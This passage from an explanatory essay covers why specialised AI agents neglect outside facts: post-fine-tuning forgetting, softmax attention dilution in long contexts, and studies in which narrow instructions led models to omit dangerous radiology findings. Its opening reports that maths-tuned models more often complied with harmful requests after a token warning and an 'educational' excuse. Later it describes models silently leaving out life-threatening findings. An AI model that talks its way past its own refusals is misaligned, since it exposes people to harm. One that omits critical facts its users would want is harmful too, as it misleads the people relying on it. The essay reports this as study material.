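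Methods can also carry over to areas where they are unwanted. After the same maths training, the models complied with harmful requests more often. In many responses, they began with a warning and then gave an excuse to continue, such as an educational purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to work around obstacles, including their own refusals.

These experiments began with base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. A base model has fewer learned behaviours to lose than the finished assistant a shop would probably buy.

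### Lost knowledge, lost calibration and changed habits

One of the worst results in Huan and colleagues' study was on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented facts. The score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after tuning. The usual version of this test asks for a yes or no, so guessing would get about half the answers right. The tuned model had therefore probably stopped answering in a format the scoring program could read, and it may not have lost any knowledge.

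Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found similar problems by tracking individual questions instead of averages. If a model loses 10 correct answers out of 100 and gains 10 others, its average doesn't change, but remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Some models that had trained on a lot of code did much worse, but often because they didn't answer in the expected format. These models gave the number instead of the letter when the lettered options were numbers, or put the answer inside a piece of Python. Showing one kind of coding model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem.

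Training an agent for one domain can change its habits enough that it appears to neglect outside information. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, and measured knowledge separately from habits. After supervised tuning on legal data, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4% in the Llama models and 11% in the Gemma models. Their answers became 36% and 39% shorter, and covered 14% and 19% less of the relevant information. The Qwen models changed much less on all three measures. When the researchers then trained the Llama models on pairs of better and worse answers, coverage rose to 5% above its original level. This further training is unlikely to have restored that many lost facts, so the models had probably just become terse. A kettle agent that has become terse in the same way might leave household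 income out of its daily note but still explain why it matters when asked.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a model that lost much of its ability to use software tools after specialising in proving theorems. The researchers gave it 100 examples of tool use, all from theorem proving, and its general tool use improved substantially. So few examples from one domain could hardly have taught the ability from scratch, so the specialised training must have suppressed at least part of it without erasing it.

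Specialised training could also worsen an agent's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. An agent that rightly gave a slump a 30% chance might say 3% in the same circumstances after fine-tuning on calm years. It could still define a slump, list the signs of one and write as fully as before, so tests of knowledge and habits would miss the change. CapTrack counts how often a model hedges but doesn't compare its confidence with its accuracy, which is a serious gap because neglecting outside information leads to misjudgement when the agent is overconfident.

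Of these three kinds of damage, only lost knowledge fits the idea that a specialist has run out of storage. The owner can tell them apart with fairly simple tests. If the tuned agent answers well when asked directly or shown a few examples of the right format, its habits have changed. If it still fails where the original model succeeds, it has probably lost knowledge, or at least can no longer reach it without retraining. Testing calibration takes longer because it requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

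### What makes forgetting predictable

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned small models 1,500 times on text from 12 domains. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on the general text from its original training, and this formula predicted it closely:

rise in loss = A × D<sup>β</sup> / ((1 + Bp) × N)<sup>α</sup> + E

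D is the number of tokens of domain text available, N is the number of parameters in the model, and *p* is the share of general text mixed into the training. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting rises with the amount of domain text and falls with model size. The small constant E comes mostly from restarting training at a higher learning rate, so it would remain even if the training used only general text.

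With 30 million tokens of domain text, the fitted constants give these rises in loss:

| Model and domain | No general text | 1% general text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters, maths problems | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 1.27 billion parameters, maths problems | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 41 million parameters, Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1.27 billion parameters, Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A rise of 1.82 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability. A rise of 0.12 means that the probability is about 11% lower. Training on the maths problems does more damage than training on Wikipedia because the problems are less like the general text, and mixing some of that text back in also helps more when training on them. According to the formula, mixing in 1% general text reduces the damage from training on the maths problems as much as making the model 92 times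 larger.

Storage does become the limit in some models. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 2 to 4 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. When they then taught both models Spanish and used replay to protect the original abilities, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had little storage left and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Companies often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run, so a cheap kettle agent may be closer to this limit than a large one.

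A model that is short of storage loses some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares an ideal learner with fixed capacity to someone packing a knapsack, because it first stores whatever reduces error most for the space it needs. When a small set of fact-rich text is mixed with ordinary web text, its facts become worth storing only once the model's capacity or the set's share of the data passes a threshold. The kettle agent's attention to household income had a similar threshold.

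Results for larger models are more mixed. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgot. Half of their supervised training data was already general, and replacing the legal half with general data did not reliably reduce forgetting. The source of the general data may be one reason. Bethune and colleagues mixed in the same text that their models had first learned from, while Thede and colleagues used public collections of instructions and answers. Marek and colleagues found that the source can matter a great deal. They taught a small Llama model to write code for designing chips, and replay almost eliminated forgetting when the training penalised any change in the model's predictions. But when they simply trained the model on general text from another developer, it forgot more than it did without replay.

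The training method had a clearer effect in Thede and colleagues' study. Under matched training conditions, average scores fell by 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning and by 2.7% after training on preferences.

Distance between domains is harder to use as a guide, because a domain can be far from the model's original training text or far from the subject in which the owner tests it. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that after a Llama model was tuned on a small set of reasoning problems, its engineering score fell by 12% and its physics score by 6%, while history and business each fell by less than 0.3%. The largest drops were in subjects that also depend on calculation. If tuning did the most harm to distant subjects, history should have fallen more than engineering. An owner who checks the kettle agent only on remote general knowledge could therefore miss damage to related skills, such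 as forecasting demand.

### Why scores still rise together

The best models in one domain tend to be good at nearly everything. If training for one ability often damaged another, they might be expected to be poor in other domains. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, which compares model rankings on 17 tests, the median correlation between two tests is 0.73. It is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. The pattern is weaker in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between tests of human mental abilities.

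Psychologists use the term general factor for what tests of different abilities have in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that general intelligence in this sense refers to correlations between abilities, not to their number. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half the variation in models' scores, and every test contributes to it positively. A much smaller second component combines strength in agent tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. It is called Claudiness because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Other studies disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three and another that found one.

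A general factor can exist across models even if training each model in one domain lowers its scores in another. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on pricing, and 45, 62 and 78 on economics. Fine-tuning on pricing then raises each model's pricing score by 5 points and lowers its economics score by 3. The model that is best at pricing is still best at economics, even though all three are worse at economics than before. The correlation between domains compares different models, whereas a test of forgetting compares each model's scores before and after tuning.

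The models in these comparisons were also built with very different amounts of resources. Some of Epoch AI's data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. More computation and data can raise every score at once, just as a larger capacity lets the kettle agent follow both local demand and household income. The correlations would probably be lower across a narrower range of models.

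Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve individually because customers want them all. The gains that Ren and colleagues got from an arithmetic game fit the first explanation. Claude's record fits the second, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the second explanation is right, a kettle agent will be good at economics only if someone has also worked to improve that ability.

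Benchmarks also tend to test one ability at a time, whereas the kettle agent has to use its pricing skill and its general knowledge in the same decision. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities after supervised fine-tuning, and describes how this loss can also ruin answers inside the domain. In one of its tests, a model has to solve a maths problem and answer in lowercase letters only, and it fails if it solves the problem but ignores the restriction. A comparable test for the kettle agent would supply a month of sales and an income figure, and set a problem that requires both. The owner should run this test before and after tuning.

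## Checking what a long context does to outside facts

An agent can keep its knowledge of the economy through fine-tuning and still overlook a line about household income because its context window also contains tens of thousands of tokens of sales records. Language models often get worse at finding a fact as the text around it gets longer. Part of the reason is that attention weights add up to a fixed total, which is divided among all the tokens in the window.

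### How the weights come to sum to one

Inside a transformer, each token is represented by a long list of numbers. An attention head multiplies that list by three tables of parameters to produce three shorter lists, called the token's query, key and value. To process the newest token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. For each key, it multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the lists' length. The result is a score, *z*, which is high when the key matches the query well.

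The head then turns the scores into weights. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for all T tokens:

weight of token j = e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>z<sub>T</sub></sup>)

The weights sum to one because each is a share of the same total. Computer scientists call the step that produces them softmax. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results to get its output.

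Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to each score gives about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 raises the total to 18.5 and lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although the first token's score hasn't changed.

### The dilution bound

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this effect score dilution and prove a limit on the weight that a relevant token can get. Let the relevant token have score *z*, and suppose that at least *m* other tokens, the distractors, score no lower than z − Δ. Each distractor then adds at least e<sup>z−Δ</sup> to the total. The relevant token's weight is therefore at most e<sup>z</sup> / (e<sup>z</sup> + m × e<sup>z−Δ</sup>), which simplifies to

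1 / (1 + m × e<sup>−Δ</sup>)

If Δ is 5, e<sup>−Δ</sup> is about 0.0067. With 1,000 distractors the limit is 1/(1 + 6.7), about 0.13. With 100,000 it is 1/(1 + 674), about 0.0015. The last column of the table gives the margin at which the relevant token gets half the weight if all the distractors have the same score.

| Distractors | Highest possible weight, Δ = 5 | Highest possible weight, Δ = 10 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.5 |
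|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The margin needed, Δ, is the natural logarithm of the number of distractors, *m*, because e<sup>Δ</sup> has to be as large as *m*. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the margin. In Bansal and colleagues' general version, a relevant token is certain to get a weight of at least 1 − ε if it outscores each of the other T − 1 tokens by ln((T − 1)(1 − ε)/ε).

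A logarithm grows slowly, so a text a thousand times longer may need only twice the margin. But scores in a given model can't grow without limit. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, prove that if all scores stay within fixed limits, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For example, if a head's scores always lie between −5 and 5, no token can outscore another by more than 10, and the Δ = 10 column shows the best the head can do. Their proof covers softmax and any similar rule that doesn't depend on the text's length. Their experiments are less informative about current agents, because they tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on passages of up to 1,024 tokens from *War and Peace*.

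### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to one head processing one token. Even a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters has 448 heads across 28 layers, so another head may pick up a fact that this one misses.

Also, only distractors with scores close to the relevant token's count toward the bound. Suppose a window holds 100,000 tokens besides the relevant one, but 50 of them score 5 below it and the rest 15 below. The relevant token's weight is about 0.73. A long text is therefore harmless to a head that scores the relevant token well above the rest.

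Models that reason before they answer get more chances to find a fact, since every token they write produces new queries. Bansal and colleagues show that the share of a fact's information that a reasoning token can pick up directly in one head is no larger than the token's attention weight on that fact. A thousand reasoning tokens that all give the income line a tiny weight therefore add little. But if the agent happens to write "check whether households are short of money", the next queries may match the income line much better. Once the agent has copied the income figure into its reasoning, later tokens can read it from there.

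Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks in which they could lengthen the text without changing the relevant part. In one, they put a one-line bug into a real code library and showed the model between 5 and 10,000 lines around it. In the other, the model had to find the single faulty entry in a bank's transaction log of 25 to 500 operations. Accuracy fell sharply as the text grew. Reasoning tokens improved accuracy on short texts but made little difference on the longest ones.

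In both tasks the distractors resemble the target, since a faulty transaction looks much like a sound one. A line about household income looks quite different from a kettle sale, so these results may overstate how easily an agent looking for that line would miss it among sales records.

### Retrieval among ten thousand documents

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 10,000 short documents, or about a million tokens, and asked which one best answered a question. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model from Google, picked the right document for 95.0% of web search questions with 500 documents and 16.2% with 10,000. BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model the researchers had trained for this task, fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

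Dilution may not explain all of this. The full collection was harder as well as longer, because it contained 24 deliberately chosen near misses for every question, while the 500-document version consisted of the 400 correct documents and 100 others drawn at random. A conventional search model also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, although it scores each document separately and so can't suffer from dilution. Gemini's result is close enough to this that the near misses could account for most of its decline.

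The evidence for dilution is clearer on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. At the largest size, the conventional search model still found 79.5% of the documents, while BlockSearch found 0.5%. Gollapudi and colleagues also examined BlockSearch's internal activity on the web search questions. In the layer where the model starts to settle on an answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so the later layers received a signal of similar strength, made up almost entirely of the wrong documents. If the same thing happens in a pricing agent, dilution could contribute to misjudgement as well as neglect, since the agent would have plenty of material for a confident answer. This is a guess, because the study didn't measure confidence.

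With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the correct document first for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. So in some cases the model failed to name the correct document even though a head had ranked it first. With 10,000 documents, the figure for heads also dropped, to 8%.

BlockSearch was trained on at most 256 documents at a time, and the largest test was about 40 times longer. Its near-total collapse is therefore a poor guide to how models trained on long texts would perform.

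### Mechanisms that reduce dilution

The proofs suggest that a designer could remedy the problem by making softmax depend on length, reducing the number of competing tokens, or training the model to produce larger margins. Gollapudi and colleagues tried the first two on BlockSearch. Scalable softmax multiplies every score by a constant times the logarithm of the number of documents, so margins widen as the collection grows. Routing uses the scores from an early layer to choose 256 documents, and the later layers process only those. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method found the right document.

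| Method | Web search, 500 documents | Web search, 10,000 documents | HotpotQA, 500 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| BlockSearch with scalable softmax | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| BlockSearch with routing | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Conventional search model | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

Scalable softmax achieved this even though it raised the correct document's share of the attention in the examined layer only from 0.18% to 1.9%, which was evidently enough in many cases.

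Some attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of the text, which usually carries no meaning. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when nothing in the window is relevant, and the first token absorbs the unneeded weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model with 15 billion parameters gave its first token 46.7% of all attention. Its developers then added a gate that lets a head output almost nothing, and the share dropped to 4.8%. On a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

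Letting heads opt out doesn't always help, however. Gollapudi and colleagues added a learned constant to the softmax total for much the same purpose, and BlockSearch's score on the web search questions rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters each and found that gating didn't reduce attention to the first token. That attention also changed independently of how evenly the models recalled facts from different positions. These models are too small to settle what happens in large ones, but a developer who removes the excess attention to the first token shouldn't assume that the model now recalls facts from the middle of a document as well as from the end.

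Training can also widen the margins. Bansal and colleagues had a model process a long text once, then trained it briefly on short passages from that text, changing only the parameters that produce queries. Updating the whole model would take far too much computation, since one step on a text of 100,000 tokens takes about as much as generating 120,000 tokens. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, average scores rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-context benchmarks. The method also worked better than using the same computation to generate reasoning tokens.

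An owner would probably specialise a kettle agent by ordinary fine-tuning, which may not improve its handling of long texts. In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of agents at work. In a sample of 4,096 tokens, the tuned model gave 30.1% of its attention to the first five tokens and only 13.5% to the instructions and tool results. A modified training procedure raised the share for instructions and tool results to 41.4%. On a test that hides facts in long stories, ordinary fine-tuning brought essentially no improvement over the original model, while the modified version scored 14.2 points higher than the ordinary one at 4,000 tokens and 9.6 points higher at 32,000.

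### How the newest models score

Nearly all of these experiments used small models, and the largest commercial models have improved quickly. A common test is OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation in which the user makes several almost identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must then reproduce the answer to a particular one. According to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context*, scores on the eight-request version at a million tokens in early 2026 ranged from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 36.6%.

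By September the problem had almost disappeared from this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties of long contexts.

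On harder tests, models still do worse as the context gets longer. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of links between items, and the model must follow them outward from a starting point, so the answer depends on many scattered entries. Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Artificial tests can also overstate a model's ability. Gollapudi and colleagues describe a 4-billion-parameter model that was almost perfect at finding planted sentences but found the right document for only 16% of the web search questions in the full collection.

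All these tests specify what the model should look for, so they are a weak guide to whether it will use a fact that nobody asks about. GPT-6 Astra could very probably find the income line in a million tokens if its owner asked for it, but the kettle agent's owner asks for a price instead.

Dilution is also an unlikely explanation for neglect in short jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of a million tokens for Anthropic's November 2026 model, and a month of kettle sales with a summary of economic statistics would fill very little of it. If an agent built on such a model ignores the statistics, the owner should look for another cause first.

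### Whether models have an "attention budget"

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) is the best-known statement in AI engineering of the idea that attention is scarce. It says that language models, like people with their limited working memory, have an "attention budget", and that every new token "depletes this budget by some amount". One reason it gives is that a text of *n* tokens contains n<sup>2</sup> pairs of tokens, which stretches the model's ability to relate them. The other is that training data contains fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic predicts that performance will decline gradually with length rather than collapse at some point.

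The phrase has a sound basis in softmax, since each head divides a fixed total. The experiments also support the accompanying advice to keep irrelevant material out of the window. But "budget" wrongly suggests something that a model uses up. Every head starts again with a total of one at each new token, so an agent that has worked on kettles all morning has as much attention to distribute as it had when it started. However, the text that the work left in its window may now compete with other facts.

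Tokens also don't receive equal amounts of attention. A distractor that scores 15 below the relevant token adds less than a millionth as much to the softmax total, so even thousands of them barely reduce the relevant token's weight. The argument from n<sup>2</sup> pairs is also weaker than it looks. Each of the *n* tokens has weights that sum to one in every head, so the average weight per pair is about 1/*n*, but a relevant fact can receive more than the average.

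Anthropic's other reason, the shortage of long training texts, is something developers can change. So are several of the causes that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives for its claim that usable context grows more slowly than advertised context. These include rarely trained positions, the way models encode word order, and crowding in softmax. Whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra removed most of the errors on MRCR at the greatest lengths within one generation of models, which would have been harder if the basic arithmetic set the limit.

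Readers may also confuse the phrase with capacity in the theory of rational inattention, where capacity limits how many bits of information can affect a decision. Attention weights limit only proportions, so a head that gives a fact twice the weight doesn't necessarily take in twice the information, and adding up the weights doesn't measure bits.

Some newer designs come closer to a real budget. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a large Chinese model in which 69 of the 93 layers keep a record of fixed size, however long the text gets, instead of keeping every earlier token available. Older material in that record fades as new material comes in, so more text about kettles may well leave less room for anything else. The other 24 layers still compute weights over the whole window.

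In an ordinary transformer, the facts in the context window share a fixed amount of attention, and a fact gets little of it when many others match the model's current query about as well or better.

### Filling the window and trimming it

This matters for a specialised agent because its task shapes its queries. Suppose the kettle agent is working out a price, and one token in its window records that household incomes have fallen. When a head processes a sentence about why demand might be low, that token may score 5 above the sales records. With 1,000 tokens of records, its weight is at most 0.13. Suppose the owner then adds customer reviews, supplier emails and two years of past prices, and 100,000 tokens now score within 5 of it. The limit falls to 0.0015, so material from inside the domain can crowd out a fact from outside it.

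Suppose the head is processing a sentence about yesterday's profit margin. The sales records may score 2 above the income token, in which case 100 of them are enough to reduce the income token's weight to 1/(1 + 100 × e<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.0014. A short window full of well-matched domain text can therefore hide an outside fact as thoroughly as a very long one. A larger window or a better long-context model wouldn't help much here, because the head is correctly giving little weight to something its query doesn't call for, and the agent instead needs some reason to ask a different question.

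Trimming the window helps with the first situation. If the owner cuts the 100,000 competing tokens to 100 and keeps the income line, its possible weight rises to 0.60. The domain work should benefit too, since an unusual sale competes with fewer others. But an owner who keeps whatever seems relevant to kettle prices will probably throw out the income line early. Routing has the same weakness. If the income report ranks 900th of 10,000 documents for the question "what should this kettle cost today?", a shortlist of 256 leaves it out.

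A fact that has dropped out of the context window can no longer affect the agent's decisions. Dilution is usually less serious, because a diluted fact is still there when a later question calls for it. Anthropic similarly warns that agents that summarise their own history to save space can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Household income, for example, seems irrelevant in a calm month, but the agent may no longer have it by the time sales fall.

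An owner can test why an agent ignores an income line by placing the line at the same relative position in three context windows: a short one, a long one full of kettle records, and an equally long one full of unrelated text. If the agent uses the line everywhere except among the kettle records, the domain material is causing the neglect. If it uses the line only in the short window, length is the likelier cause. If it ignores the line even in the short window, length isn't the cause, and the owner should look at what the task asks for.

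## Testing whether a narrow instruction hides outside facts

An owner can test how much a narrow instruction affects what an agent reports by giving it the same records twice, once with its usual narrow instruction and once with an open one. In the most direct study of this kind, an ordinary narrow request led some models to leave out life-threatening facts that they almost always reported when asked openly, though one model usually reported them even with the narrow request.

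### The test step by step

The owner needs inputs that each contain the material for the assigned task and one important fact outside it. For the kettle agent, these could be 50 sets of monthly records, each with a line stating that local household incomes have fallen sharply. The owner first gives the agent an open instruction, such as "report everything important in these records". Suppose the agent mentions the fall in incomes for 40 of the 50 sets. The owner discards the other ten, because the agent left the fact out even when asked for everything important, so a later omission couldn't be attributed to the narrow instruction.

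The agent then gets its usual instruction, such as "explain this month's sales and set a price", for each of the 40 remaining sets. Each run starts a new session so that the agent can't see its earlier answer. If the agent mentions incomes for only 10 sets, then for the other 30, or 75%, it has left out a fact it can report.

Some of those omissions may be due to chance, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the instruction had no effect and the agent always mentioned incomes 80% of the time, about 40 sets would still be kept in the test, and the agent would omit incomes from about eight of them. The owner can estimate the number of chance omissions by running the open instruction a second time on the same 40 sets. If that run omits incomes from four sets, the narrow instruction accounts for about 26 of the 30 omissions.

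The owner also needs to check for false alarms by running the same records without the line about incomes. An agent that blames the economy every month would never omit the fact, so it would pass the test without reading the line. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, used a similar control. They gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems in two versions, one valid and one made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems but also 14 of the valid ones, and the only reason it ever gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

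Finally, the owner should check that the agent did its assigned job under the narrow instruction. An agent that leaves out incomes and also sets an absurd price may have misread the records. When the rest of the answer is good, the omission is harder to spot and is better evidence of the instruction's effect.

### What models left out of radiology reports

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, ran this test on seven models. The main part used 64 invented radiology texts, which paired each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings elsewhere in the body. One of these findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. Four models got every text with each of three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give "a detailed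 work-up of the nodule", and the strict one was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. A dangerous finding counted as reported only if two language models, acting as judges, both found it in the answer.

| Model | Open instruction | Focused instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
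| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

When Shin repeated the focused instruction three weeks later, the models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed it but left out the dangerous finding in 69% to 75% of cases. A grader who scored only the nodule work-up would have rated these answers highly.

Shin also wrote 36 driving texts, each describing the vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, the four models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. When told to report only on that vehicle, they still mentioned the hazard in 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the difference from the radiology results to a child in the road standing out more than a finding in a radiology text. But the radiology request was for a detailed work-up and the driving request only for a status report,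 so the texts alone may not explain the difference.

A third part used images and closely followed the gorilla experiments with people. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which made 48 pictures. When asked to count pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. On pictures without an added object, no model claimed to see one while counting ribs. GPT-4o claimed to see one in 36% of these pictures when asked to describe everything, so some of the objects it reported under that instruction may have been guesses.

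A later audit found that the 12 images included two duplicates, a labelled drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. Removing them hardly changed the results for the star. But the star has no medical importance, so the radiology texts are better evidence about facts that matter.

### Three flagship models

Shin then gave 24 radiology texts to the leading models of three companies. Under the two narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0% to 9%, and GPT-5 in none. All three reported it every time under the open instruction.

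The GPT-5 result is based on few cases, because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Only 9 valid pairs of answers remained for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. If the instruction made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and nine changes would all go in the same direction only about once in 256 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The missing answers are a bigger concern because they probably weren't lost at random. GPT-5 may have reasoned longest about the texts in which it noticed something besides the nodule, and those answers would then be the most likely to be missing.

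Shin then gave Opus 4.8 a stricter instruction, which forbade it to mention any other finding or any safety warning and under which such mentions would count as failures. Opus 4.8 still reported the dangerous finding in 96% of the 24 cases. One answer began with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore".

Size alone can't explain this, since GPT-4o left out as much as the far smaller GPT-4o mini. Shin suggests that companies differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers in training. This is plausible, but only the companies could check it.

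### Why limited capacity is a poor explanation

If an agent has a fixed capacity, more work inside its domain should leave less capacity for outside facts. Shin tested something close to this by asking four models to report on 24 radiology texts, with zero to three questions about the nodule added to the request. The models reported the dangerous finding every time when the request had no nodule question, but almost never when it had one.

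The drop in reporting from zero questions to one fits a capacity account, but the results for two and three questions don't. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding in 0% of cases with one question and 88% with three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also partly recovered. The two OpenAI models stayed at zero. If the first question had used up a scarce resource, two more should have made reporting worse. The open request, which asked for everything, was also the largest task, and every model managed it.

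Answer length is a better clue. Answers averaged 189 characters with one question, 435 with two, 1,046 with three and 1,770 under the open request. The models had no length limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the short answers. Shin's explanation is that a narrow question commits a model to a narrow answer, and that some models include the dangerous finding again as the answer widens. But the number of questions and the length changed together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Asking a single question and requiring a 200-word answer would help.

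These results count against the simple idea that nodule work leaves the model too little capacity for anything else, but rational inattention allows another explanation. A request for a nodule work-up may lead the model to act as if other findings had no weight in its objective. More capacity wouldn't help such a model, but a different request might. The texts were also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that fill a context window.

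### Whether the model is only doing what it was told

Shin argues that obeying a narrow instruction is how a model comes to overlook outside facts, not a rival explanation for the oversight. This answers the objection that a model asked about a nodule does nothing wrong by answering only about the nodule. Shin points out that people in the gorilla experiments also missed the gorilla because they had been told to count passes. Doctors can be misled in the same way. In one study that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether they could rule out a melanoma.

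The reply works better for the focused instruction than for the strict one. Under the strict instruction, a model can mention the pneumothorax only by disobeying, so a score of 0% mostly measures obedience. The focused instruction asks for a detailed work-up of the nodule but doesn't forbid mentioning other findings. A radiologist who got that request and saw a tension pneumothorax would tell someone at once. The person asking would want that, so a model that doesn't mention it follows the wording of the request but fails its purpose.

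"Blindness" is still a misleading word for this, because the experiment shows only what the models reported, and they may have registered information they didn't report. Shin accepts that the mechanism is probably different in models.

The kettle agent's case also differs from the radiology texts because the outside fact affects the assigned task. A model can leave out a pneumothorax and still describe a nodule perfectly, but a fall in household incomes changes the best price for a kettle. If the agent doesn't mention incomes, it may have taken them into account anyway, or it may have set the wrong price.

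### How reliable the numbers are

Shin worked alone and without outside funding, and no other group appears to have repeated the study. The 64 radiology texts reuse eight nodules and eight findings, so they vary less than 64 independent texts would. When Shin's analysis allowed for this, the 95% range for the focused instruction was 0% to 23% for GPT-4o and 33% to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both still far below 100%.

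No doctor checked the answers. The two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested, although Haiku's scores barely changed when Shin removed it as a judge of its own answers. In the main experiments, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they would have missed a warning near the end of a long one. In the later run, they read the full answers, and the two OpenAI models reported the dangerous finding in 19% to 20% of cases instead of 8% to 9%, still leaving it out about four times in five. Changes to the models between the runs could also have contributed to the increase.

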